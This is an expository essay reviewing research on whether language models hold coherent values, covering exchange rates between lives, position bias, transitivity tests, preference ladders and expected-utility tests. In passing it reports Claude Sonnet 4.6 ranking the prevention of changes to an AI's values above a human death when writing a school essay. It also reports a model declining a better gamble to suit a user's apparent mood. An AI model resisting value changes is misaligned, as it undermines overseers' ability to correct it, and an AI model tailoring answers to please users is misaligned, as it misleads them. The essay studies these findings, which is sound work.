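The paper prompted a long argument online between its first author, Mantas Mazeika, and several critics. One critic objected that saying a model is "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life sounds like a prediction about how it would give military advice or divide a charity's budget, which the experiments had not tested.

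Another, who writes under the name nostalgebraist, ran the released code with different wording. The original prompt might offer a choice between 600 Christians saved from terminal illness and 500 Muslims saved from it. It does not mention what happens to the other group. In the new version, one option is that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other is that 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die. The results for GPT-4o were as follows:

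| Value of one life | Original wording | Cost stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian, compared with Japanese | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American, compared with Japanese | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim, compared with atheist | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian, compared with atheist | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them shrank. One Nigerian life was worth about 12 American lives with the original wording and about two with the new wording. Nostalgebraist wasn't sure the remaining differences were larger than the noise.

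One possible reason is that the new wording mentions each number twice and makes it obvious that more people die under one option. If this made GPT-4o give more weight to the numbers, *a* would rise and the exchange rates would move towards 1 even if its attitude to the groups stayed the same. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

Nostalgebraist's explanation is that the models were answering a different question from the one intended. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, had a 68 per cent probability of choosing to receive $30 over saving a Muslim from terminal illness. When asked to explain, it wrote that the money would benefit it directly, as if the patient's fate did not depend on the choice. It seemed to be picking the more welcome of two pieces of news, and a gift of $30 from a stranger is rarer than a recovery from serious illness. When the prompt stated that the patient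 would die if the model took the money, the probability of saving the patient rose above 99.9 per cent.

Mazeika replied that he could not reproduce the $30 answer and that GPT-4o-mini saved the patient more than 95 per cent of the time. Nostalgebraist then repeated the request and found that the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes favoured the patient by about 90 to 10. One pattern or the other would persist for a while, and neither of them found the cause. The $30 answer is therefore weak evidence, but the results in the table don't depend on it. Mazeika also pointed out that sums of money were near the bottom of the fitted ranking, below the lives.

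His more important reply was that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities need not match. The researchers had intended the model to compare what each piece of news implied about the world, with everything else at its usual level. But if so, the exchange rates don't measure how much the model values a life. Nostalgebraist pointed out that news of someone recovering from malaria is simply good if it comes from Nigeria, but in the United States it may mean an outbreak has begun. Someone who valued all lives equally could therefore still prefer the news from Nigeria.

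Mazeika answered that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so learning of a case reveals nothing unusual about a country. He also thought that describing patients "who would otherwise die" made clear that only one group would survive. Nostalgebraist doubted that the main results were based on that wording, since the released code seemed to plot a version without it. Mazeika said that adding it had barely changed the utilities.

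These replies are hard to reconcile. If the original wording already made clear that the other group would die, saying so explicitly should have changed little, but it cut the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives from about six to below two. If the original wording did not make this clear, the model was not choosing whom to save. In either case, the large figures are poor evidence of how GPT-4o would trade lives.

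The claim that GPT-4o is selfish has a similar problem. In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, nostalgebraist found that the model valued healthy years more for "you" than for "you (an AI assistant)", and less still for an AI assistant described in the third person. If a model doesn't take "you" to mean an AI, it may be favouring the person in the conversation rather than itself.

Mazeika accepted that a model does not have a single utility function. He announced further results in which exchange rates came much closer to 1 when the model reasoned before choosing, and compared the two sets of values to a person's quick and considered reactions. He maintained that both are real, because how good an outcome seems can depend on how long the model has to think about it. That position is reasonable, but it means that the model does not weigh everything on one scale, and that a clinic using a reasoning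 model would learn little about its advice from exchange rates measured without reasoning.

### Does always picking "A" mean indifference?

Nostalgebraist noticed that GPT-4o-mini's choice between the patient and the $30 depended on which came first. When the order was reversed, the model chose to save the patient with 99.999 per cent probability. Mazeika replied that models pick the same letter in both orders when they are indifferent, much as a person with no preference might always tick the first box. If he is right, a model can show order effects and still have coherent values.

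The revised paper gives two arguments for this view. First, averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices across many models. Second, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but in both orders it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. So its choices depended on the options, and $3,000 and the car seem to have nearly equal utility for it.

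A fixed bonus for one position, like the one in the earlier investment example, also explains these results. If the bonus for "A" outweighs a slight preference for the car over $3,000, GPT-4o picks "A" in both orders. Averaging the two orders then gives an even split although the preference is real, a limitation that *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) points out. Averaging improves the fit under this explanation too, because it cancels the bonus whatever its cause.

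Buchanan and Foster found that position bias in choices between two investments was concentrated where the options were close in value. That supports Mazeika's claim that order effects appear when a model is nearly indifferent between the options, but a fixed bonus for the option in a particular position would produce the same pattern.

Other findings are evidence against models having a settled way of expressing indifference. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested factual multiple-choice questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer might reasonably treat the options as equal. Position bias was smaller in larger models and when models were asked to reason step by step, as one would expect if it came from uncertainty. But for some models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, putting five sample questions with answers in the prompt made the bias worse, so part of it can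 come from the prompt.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a study of how models choose between texts, found that GPT-3.5 picked the first text in 11 per cent of trials in one run and 49 per cent in another run of the same test that day. A learned habit for handling ties should be steadier, although GPT-3.5 is an old model. The study also shows how much averaging can hide. When Llama 3.1 judged product descriptions it had written, order alone decided 72 per cent of the comparisons. It chose the model-written text in 83 per cent of the comparisons that came out the same way in both orders, but in only 63 per cent of all trials.

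A better test would use the fact that a slight improvement breaks a true tie. The tester would first find a pair, such as $3,000 and the car, for which the model picks "A" in both orders, and check that it prefers $3,050 to $3,000 in both orders. The tester would then offer $3,050 or the car, again in both orders. A model that was exactly indifferent between the original pair should now take the money both times. If the model still picks "A" both times, the tester can keep raising the amount until the answer changes, then return to $3,000 and improve the car instead.

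The width of the range of amounts over which a model always picks "A" matters most. If a model picks "A" in both orders at $3,000 and again at $4,000, it can't be exactly indifferent between the options in both cases, because then $3,000 and $4,000 would be equally good. The published example has only three amounts, so GPT-4o's range could be anywhere from a few dollars to almost $9,000 wide.

A wide range would not prove that the model has a bonus for position. People who can't decide between a car and a holiday often still can't decide when someone adds $50 to the holiday, possibly because they find the two hard to compare rather than equally good. To tell which explanation is right, the tester could look at the probabilities of "A" and "B" as well as the answers. If a position bonus is masking a real preference, each extra $50 should slightly raise the probability of the option with the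 money, even while the answer stays the same. If the model has no preference, the probabilities should barely change.

Without such a test, an even split could reflect either indifference or a preference for the option in one position. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that Claude Opus split its choices almost evenly on questions of taste, such as what to name a café, but could not determine which explanation was correct.

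### Newer models and other contexts

In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium ran a similar exchange-rate test on newer models, which the forum post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* summarises. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, saving a white person from terminal illness counted for one-eighth as much as saving a black person and one-eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's choices weighted all groups almost equally except white people, who counted for one-twentieth as much as the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave much the same results as GPT-5. Grok 4 Fast's choices were roughly even across race and sex. All the models favoured saving women over men, usually by smaller margins.

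The large gaps in the original results were evidently not unique to GPT-4o. But the method was similar, so the same doubts apply to the size of the ratios. A further reason for caution is that Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable group in the test on immigration, and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable. The two terms refer largely to the same people, so Haiku's choices must depend partly on the connotations of the words. The same may be true of other group labels. A model could associate a label with sympathetic or hostile writing without weighing the lives of the people it describes.

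In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) retested more systematically whether the utilities were stable. They noted that earlier checks had mostly made superficial changes. Mazeika and colleagues had varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and answer labels, and had placed the questions among unrelated software logs. The utilities before and after these changes were highly correlated. Trhlik and colleagues changed the task instead. The model chose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no stated task. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

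They compared every pair of 50 outcomes in both orders, ten times each. The outcomes covered human lives, money, animals, world events and the fate of AI systems. The five models were two versions of Llama, a Qwen model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The overall rankings hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. This agrees with the earlier finding that a model's ranking stays much the same when the prompt changes. But a correlation over such varied outcomes mostly reflects easy comparisons, such as nuclear war against a gift of money, and can stay high while similar outcomes change places. About 61 per cent of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two contexts. World events were the most stable, while animals, human lives and the model's own survival were among the least stable. The most alarming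 claims about models' values come from those last two categories.

To study exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The monetary value of a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. These ratios can't be compared directly with "ten American lives for one Japanese", which came from logarithmic curves. They also become erratic when the utility being divided by is close to zero. Still, they show that the trade-offs depend on the task, even when the model reasons first.

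Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smaller Llama the least. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increases with model size within one type of prompt. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results suggest that a more capable model may also adapt its choices more to the task.

The model may be changing its own preferences, or it may be engaging in a form of role-play by inferring what would suit a Reddit post or a school essay. Trhlik and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations. A person might also defend different priorities in an essay and in a casual post without having two sets of values.

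The values that a model's choices reveal can depend on the task it is given. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a single death, for six of the seven world regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. A tester who used only the prompt without a task would have found no such preference.

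## Do the value rankings hold up under stricter tests?

The original utility fit tested coherence by checking how well a ranking of outcomes, fitted to some of a model's choices, predicted the rest. Recent models do very well on this test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted such rankings to seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. For GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figure was 94.3 per cent. Two other studies from 2026 used harder tests, one of them on GPT-5.4 Mini, and found much less coherence.

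### How a good fit can come cheaply

A utility function fits well when a model's choices contain few cycles, and cycles are rare anyway when most of the comparisons are easy.

A model could look about as coherent as the largest models in the original study while choosing at random on every close question, such as whether privacy outweighs honesty. Suppose 100 outcomes fall into ten groups of ten, from catastrophes to great blessings, and a model always prefers the outcome from the better group but chooses at random within a group. Two outcomes drawn at random come from different groups 91 per cent of the time. A ranking would predict all of those choices and half of the rest, or about 95 per cent. Three random outcomes can form a cycle only if all three come from the same group, so only about one set in 500 would be circular.

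Real models probably do better than this invented one, but a high score can't show this. A tester has to use options that are harder to separate, or change the options and see whether the old choices predict the new ones.

### Why a cycle matters

The best-known argument against circular preferences is the money pump, which Wasson and colleagues cite from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. Suppose a software agent buys equipment for the clinic and prefers scanner A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A. A dealer offers to swap A for C for £10, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. It then pays £10 to swap C for B and another £10 to swap B for A. It now has the scanner it started with and £30 less.

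Critics reply that an agent who sees where the trades are leading can refuse one, since preferring C to A when those are the only options doesn't commit anyone to accepting every offer in a series. This defence is weaker for a language model that handles each offer in a separate conversation, with no record of the earlier ones. Critics also point out that a doctor choosing between silence, disclosure and a lie isn't trading anything. In their view, the argument shows only that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money if someone offers it these trades, not that any of its judgements is mistaken.

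Cycles can do harm even without a dealer. Suppose a model prefers applicant A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a firm has it compare two applicants and then compare the winner with the third. C gets the job if the firm starts with A and B, A gets it if the firm starts with B and C, and B gets it if the firm starts with A and C. The order of the comparisons decides who is hired, which could not happen if the model's preferences were transitive.

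### Seven moral principles, three kinds of ranking

Wasson and colleagues tested whether models can rank violations of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each violation was a one-sentence story, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) or the American ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). The model had to say which of two stories was morally worse.

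Seven principles give 21 pairs. The researchers used different stories at six levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders, which made twelve sets of 21 pairs for each of five models. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" from the first token and tested each set against three versions of transitivity:

- **A loose ranking.** One ranking agrees with the model's more probable answer in every pair, even if that answer has a probability of only 51 per cent.
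- **A firm ranking.** One ranking agrees with the model's answers, and the model gives each of those answers a probability of at least 90 per cent.
- **A mixture of rankings.** The model behaves as if it drew a ranking at random for each question, like a committee whose members take turns to answer. The members may disagree, but none of them has circular preferences.

A set can fit a loose ranking without fitting a mixture. Suppose a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but judges A worse than C only half the time. The loose test allows this, because an even split contradicts neither answer. But if every committee member puts A above B and B above C, every member must also put A above C. For three options, a mixture requires

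P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

and here the sum is 1.5. The rule must hold however we label the options. With seven principles there are further conditions, so the researchers had a program check whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced the model's probabilities.

A set can also fit a mixture without fitting a loose ranking. Suppose 40 per cent of the committee rank the options A, B, C, and 20 per cent rank them in each of the orders B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of 0.6, so the majority answers form a cycle even though no member's ranking does.

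The table gives the number of sets, out of twelve, that passed each test.

| Model | Loose ranking | Firm ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Passing the loose test in 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance. Only 0.24 per cent of the possible patterns of answers to 21 pairs are transitive, so a model that answered at random would almost never pass. A single cycle among the 35 possible groups of three principles is enough to fail a whole set. A probability of 0.49 where the ranking required at least 0.5 also counts as a failure, just as 0.01 would.

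Some of the cycles were clearly more than noise. GPT-5.2 failed the loose test only at the second level of severity, because of the same three stories in both orders. In these stories, a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a retired general says he would never buy an American product. DeepSeek also failed on these three stories in both orders. Position bias or chance would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

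Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some changes were small. At the first level of severity, GPT-5.2 only swapped two adjacent principles, authority and sanctity. Other changes were large. At the fourth level, Grok ranked physical care first in the original order but sixth out of seven in the reversed order, and most of the other principles also moved to the opposite end. In 8 of the 30 comparisons, the reversal changed whether the set passed the loose test.

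Position bias alone can produce a ranking that passes all three tests. If a tester lists the seven principles in a fixed sequence and always shows the earlier one first in each pair, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce that sequence as its ranking. Reversing every pair would reverse the ranking. Passing these tests therefore does not prove that a model has weighed the principles, as Wasson and colleagues also stress.

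The method is also limited because first-token answers can differ from written ones. However, few replies would have begun with anything but the two permitted numbers, since the models put at least 98 per cent of their probability on those numbers on average. The researchers also had to switch off reasoning to read the probabilities, so their results describe a model's immediate answer. A model that reasoned first might rank the principles more consistently.

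### How averaging can create a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its twelve sets, four of the five models passed both the loose test and the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its twelve sets did individually.

An example with three options shows how this can happen.

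| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | More probable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Set 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | A over C, C over B, B over A |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

Each set is a cycle and fails the mixture test, but their average gives the ranking A, B, C and passes. If every set fits a mixture, their average will too, so averaging can create this kind of order but never remove it. Averaging doesn't create firm rankings as easily, and none of the four averaged rankings passed the firm test.

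Averaging over both orders is a reasonable way to cancel position bias. But the six levels of severity used different stories, and a model could reasonably rank the principles differently for each. Its average ranking might then differ from its ranking at every level.

Wasson and colleagues say this happened, and that the averaged rankings match no individual set. Their detailed results support this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. For GPT-5.2, the most orderly model, however, they list the same ranking for the average and for the fourth level of severity in both orders. Its averaged ranking was therefore not purely a product of averaging.

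The stories may also partly explain the agreement between models. Human raters judged the physical-care violations more serious than the loyalty violations at every level. A model could therefore put physical care first because trapping cats is worse than telling a tactless joke, without ranking care above loyalty in general.

### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, are more optimistic about mixtures of rankings. They had seven open models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In nearly every case, the models' choices formed cycles too large or too frequent to come from a single ranking with equal noise in every option, even when the wording and order were fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather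 than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

This test does not directly rule out the original utility model, whose bell curves could differ in width. If one outcome's curve is very wide, a ranking can produce odd patterns, such as A nearly always beating B but only narrowly beating C, which ranks below B. But differences in width cannot explain GPT-OSS's cycle, because in the utility model the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

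Chawla and colleagues then fitted up to five rankings to each model's choices and found that several rankings often predicted its choices on unseen pairs better than one did. For the runaway car, Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five, and human answers needed between two and three. The most common human ranking favored children and pregnant women, while another favored doctors and executives.

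These results are compatible with the 13 out of 60. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings reproduced a model's probabilities exactly, for one wording and one order of the options. Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings predict better than one, which is possible without an exact fit. Their mixture also has no term for the order of the options, so differences between the two orders could look like differences between rankings.

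Each ranking also doesn't have to be a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings differed even on population, which is a matter of fact. Among 50 American cities, two of its rankings placed Denver third and the main one placed it 41st.

### Ladders of better and better outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's choices carry over to new outcomes. They took outcomes from the original utility study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing a single valued feature. They call the resulting seven steps a ladder, with the original statement at step 4. In one ladder, the original statement is that a human is happy for ten minutes. At step 1 the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and at step 7 they feel happiness more intense than any in their life so far.

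The researchers compared each step of a ladder with the same 30 fixed statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. If a model prefers the happy human to the alligator, it should also prefer the happier human, so the share of times it chooses the human should never fall from one step to the next. Tracking this share for 100 ladders against 30 statements gave 3,000 curves per model.

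Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of the curves never dipped. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1 per cent. GLM-4.5 Hybrid also scored high, but Ajayi and colleagues used one of its curves as an example of a failure. As the human became happier, the model's preference for the human over the alligator fell between steps 3 and 4 and again between steps 6 and 7.

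This is a strict pass mark. If each of the six moves up a ladder had an independent 5 per cent chance of a dip, only 74 per cent of the curves would pass. A fall from 15 choices out of 20 to 14 counts as a failure, even though the model still clearly prefers the human at both steps. A dip creates a cycle only if the human's share of choices falls from above half to below half. If that happened between steps 4 and 5, for example, the model would prefer step 4 to the alligator, the alligator to step 5, and step 5 to step 4. Only dips of this kind would let a dealer run a money pump, and the headline scores do not separate them from other dips.

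In other respects the test is too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A flat curve can be reasonable, since someone might think that no amount of happiness for ten minutes outweighs a life. But a model that always answered "A" would also get a perfect score, because its choices would split evenly at every step.

The gentler measures give a more favourable picture:

- When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.
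- In 77.2 per cent of the curves, the model's preference showed a statistically reliable rise from the lower steps to the higher ones.
- The best-fitting curve without reversals explained 93 per cent of the variation on average, although this measure accepts curves that fall throughout as well as curves that rise.
- On 95.1 per cent of the ladders, knowing the step helped to predict choices that the researchers had set aside.

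So the models usually responded to improvements in the right direction, but often not at every step.

The quality of the ladders is another concern. Ajayi and colleagues kept 100 of 146 ladders after another model, GPT-5.5, checked them. One check tested whether each step changed only the intended feature. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed it, while 115 were inconclusive and stayed eligible, so at least 91 of the final 100 had not clearly passed. The direct comparisons partly address this concern, because a model that itself prefers step 5 to step 4 and step 4 to the alligator should prefer step 5 to the alligator, whatever else changed between the steps. They do not help where two neighbouring steps are so similar that small dips are just noise.

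GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no post-training, has the lowest score, 10.1 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues see this as strong support for the view that a base model is a collection of characters from which post-training selects. However, they scored this model by its probabilities instead of counting its answers, so a curve can fail because of a dip of a fraction of a percentage point, too small to show up in a count of 20 answers. Since 87.4 per cent of the model's curves showed a reliable rise, the low score is weak evidence that its preferences lack order.

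### What reasoning changes

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Curves that never dip: without / with reasoning | Curves with a reliable rise: without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% / 58.2% | 86.1% / 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% / 74.3% | 82.3% / 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% / 58.6% | 77.2% / 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% / 80.1% | 63.5% / 58.0% |
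| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% / 74.0% | 89.6% / 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% / 70.7% | 79.1% / 75.8% |

Reasoning reduced the number of curves with dips in five of the six models, and the reduction was large in the GPT-5.4 family. Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models, had fewer such curves with reasoning than the full model had without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning contributes more to coherence than model size does.

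But reasoning also made reliable rises less common in all six models. This may be because reasoning makes a model more decisive, so that it gives the same answer at every step. The curve is then flat and can't dip. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, at least 22 per cent of all curves passed without showing a reliable rise. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves rather than a better response to the valued feature.

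A prediction test supports the same conclusion for Nano. The researchers predicted unseen choices from the step and the fixed statement, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reasoning raised Nano's score from 0.854 to 0.943. When they shuffled the step labels, so that only the fixed statements carried information, the score still rose from 0.615 to 0.679. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the steps. For the full GPT-5.4 model, the score rose from 0.913 to 0.939 with the real labels but fell slightly with the shuffled ones, which is better evidence that reasoning helped the model respond to the steps.

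Reasoning can also make position bias worse. Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing between investments. The estimated bias grew in three models (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B) and changed direction in the fourth. In the ladder test, a stronger position bias would push the curves towards a flat line at 50 per cent and could raise the score.

The GPT-5.4 models, which gained the most, also did little reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues capped these models' output at 150 to 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for Opus. Longer reasoning might have had a different effect.

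### What the original finding keeps

Mazeika and colleagues were right that models' choices are far from random. Models can distinguish better outcomes from worse ones, and a fitted ranking predicts most of their choices between the outcomes it covers. But that ranking may be coarse. It may be reliable for comparing a catastrophe with a small gift, but not for comparing two moral violations of similar weight, or a moderate improvement in someone's happiness with an animal's life.

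The results may also depend on subject matter. In the ladder test without reasoning, 68 per cent of the curves about life and species never dipped, compared with 38 per cent of those about personal freedom. With reasoning, the figures were 89 and 39 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data, where people argue more about freedom than about saving species. But the test had only four ladders on life and species and three on personal freedom, so a few badly written steps could account for much of the difference.

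The claim that coherence grows with scale has mixed support. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Ministral 3B, at 58.2 per cent, nearly matched GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may produce more coherent preferences, but they did not test this. *AI Revealed Preferences* had 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to carry out, and found fewer cycles in the more capable models. Both results can be true, because more capable models may form fewer cycles among varied tasks and still fail to respond to each small improvement in a single outcome.

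## Do models' choices fit their own stated beliefs and preferences?

In the ladder test, the models compared outcomes that were certain to happen. Most decisions involve something the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a patient is ill, so they depend on how likely each possibility is as well as how good or bad it would be. A tester can ask a model separately for its probabilities, preferences and decision, then check whether they are consistent.

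### When to treat a patient who may not be ill

In decision theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. This is the average of the utilities of the action's possible results, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(action, state).

Suppose a patient at the clinic may have an infection. If she has it, treating her is better than waiting by 90 units of utility. If she doesn't, treating her is worse than waiting by 10 units, because of the side effects. If p is the probability of infection, treatment has the higher expected utility when

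p × 90 > (1 − p) × 10,

which means when p is above 10 / (10 + 90), or 10 per cent. A more harmful drug would raise this threshold, and a more dangerous infection would lower it.

If a model's answers match these utilities and put the chance of infection at 30 per cent, but it still advises waiting, its advice contradicts its other answers. A tester who doesn't know the model's utilities can't call that advice inconsistent on its own, because those utilities may count the side effects as much worse. But if the model recommends treatment for patients with a 30 per cent chance of infection and not for similar patients with a 60 per cent chance, no fixed utilities can explain both decisions, as long as treatment helps those who are infected.

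In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that expected utility describes an agent's choices between lotteries exactly when those choices satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** the agent's preferences never form a cycle.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
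- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using theorems of this kind to evaluate language models from only their own answers. He prefers theorems about finite sets of choices because some axioms, such as continuity, place no restriction on choices among a finite number of options.

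One of these theorems concerns stated probabilities, which are coherent if nobody can construct a set of bets that is sure to lose the model money. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance that the patient is ill and a 60 per cent chance that she is well. It should be willing to pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if she is ill, and 60p for another that returns £1 if she is well. It would then pay £1.20 for the two bets and get back £1 whether she was ill or well. Andrews adds that a model could have coherent probabilities and orderly preferences but fail to combine them when it decides.

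The axioms allow different attitudes to risk. Someone who prefers a certain £40 to an even chance of £100 or nothing gives up £10 on average, but this is rational if the first £40 matters more to them than the next £60. Always choosing the option with the highest average payout is only one of many ways to satisfy the axioms.

### Gambles with stated odds

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on the four axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that economic uses of models without reasoning are poorly justified, because such models often fail even these basic requirements.

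The researchers also offered one small reasoning model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, choices between a sure amount and a gamble. The model switched sharply between them when the gamble's average payout equalled the sure amount. It would therefore take a 10 per cent chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5. It took the stated probabilities almost at face value and showed little sign of loss aversion, the human tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain.

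The model was less neutral when the odds were unknown. Tak and colleagues offered it a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance of winning and one with an unknown chance, and it strongly favoured the known odds. This choice alone breaks no axiom, because the model may put the unknown chance of winning below 50 per cent. But if it also avoided the unknown gamble when the winning and losing results were swapped, it would have to put the chance of each result below 50 per cent, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100 per cent.

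The orderly behaviour also depended on the prompt. When the researchers primed the model with fear, it almost never gambled, and when they primed it with anger, it gambled even at bad odds. In their example, the model works out that the gamble is better but declines it because the user seems to want a frightened answer. Reasoning can therefore make a model better at playing a role as well as at calculating.

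Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. They started from three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. They then correlated each model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always chooses the gamble with the higher average payout. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of choices rise and fall together perfectly across the versions.

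The models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with those of the payout maximiser at between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, had correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed with the order of the options, the framing and whether they were asked for an explanation.

Conversational models didn't behave much like people either. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human choices most closely, with a correlation of only 0.42. People were much less affected than the conversational models by the order of the options and by whether they were framed as gains or losses. The human choices had a correlation of just 0.14 with the payout maximiser's, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to choose differently from it.

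Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past results, which is closer to how a clinic learns about a treatment. All the models' choices moved away from those of a payout maximiser, moderately for the reasoning models and dramatically for the conversational models. Some change is reasonable, because 15 wins in 20 trials do not prove that the chance of winning is exactly 75 per cent. But both groups of models faced the same uncertainty, so it can't explain why the conversational models' choices moved so much further.

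Pairs of related open models suggest that the difference comes from mathematical training. The standard chat version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters belongs to the conversational group, while the version trained for mathematics behaves like a reasoning model. This makes sense, because comparing average payouts is a mathematical exercise with a checkable answer. But the reasoning models may simply have solved a familiar type of textbook problem, so their choices may reveal little about how they would weigh a risk not expressed in dollars and percentages.

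Buchanan and Foster got a different result when they had models choose between investments. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. One might offer 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees. They almost always rejected an investment with a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation, and they ranked the others consistently. But adding a third, clearly inferior investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

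These findings don't contradict those on reasoning models, because the twelve models here did a different task and didn't reason before choosing. Neither attitude to risk is irrational. But a user who asks a model to invest money without saying how much risk to take will get the model's own attitude, which Buchanan and Foster found varied between developers. They also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices then matched that level closely.

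### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A person can express a preference between two gambles by choosing one or by naming a price for each. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the two methods often give different results. People tend to choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but ask a higher price for the large one.

Suppose one gamble gives an 80 per cent chance of $5 and another gives a 20 per cent chance of $20, so each is worth $4 on average. Someone chooses the safer gamble but values it at $4 and the riskier one at $5. If they report those values honestly, they find the safer gamble as good as $4 and the riskier one as good as $5. Since they prefer $5 to $4, by transitivity they should prefer the riskier gamble, which contradicts their choice.

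A preregistered 2026 experiment, still in progress and unreviewed, found the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The models chose between the gambles in 28 pairs and priced each gamble in a separate call. At their lowest reasoning settings, they chose one gamble but priced the other higher 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.7 per cent at their highest settings.

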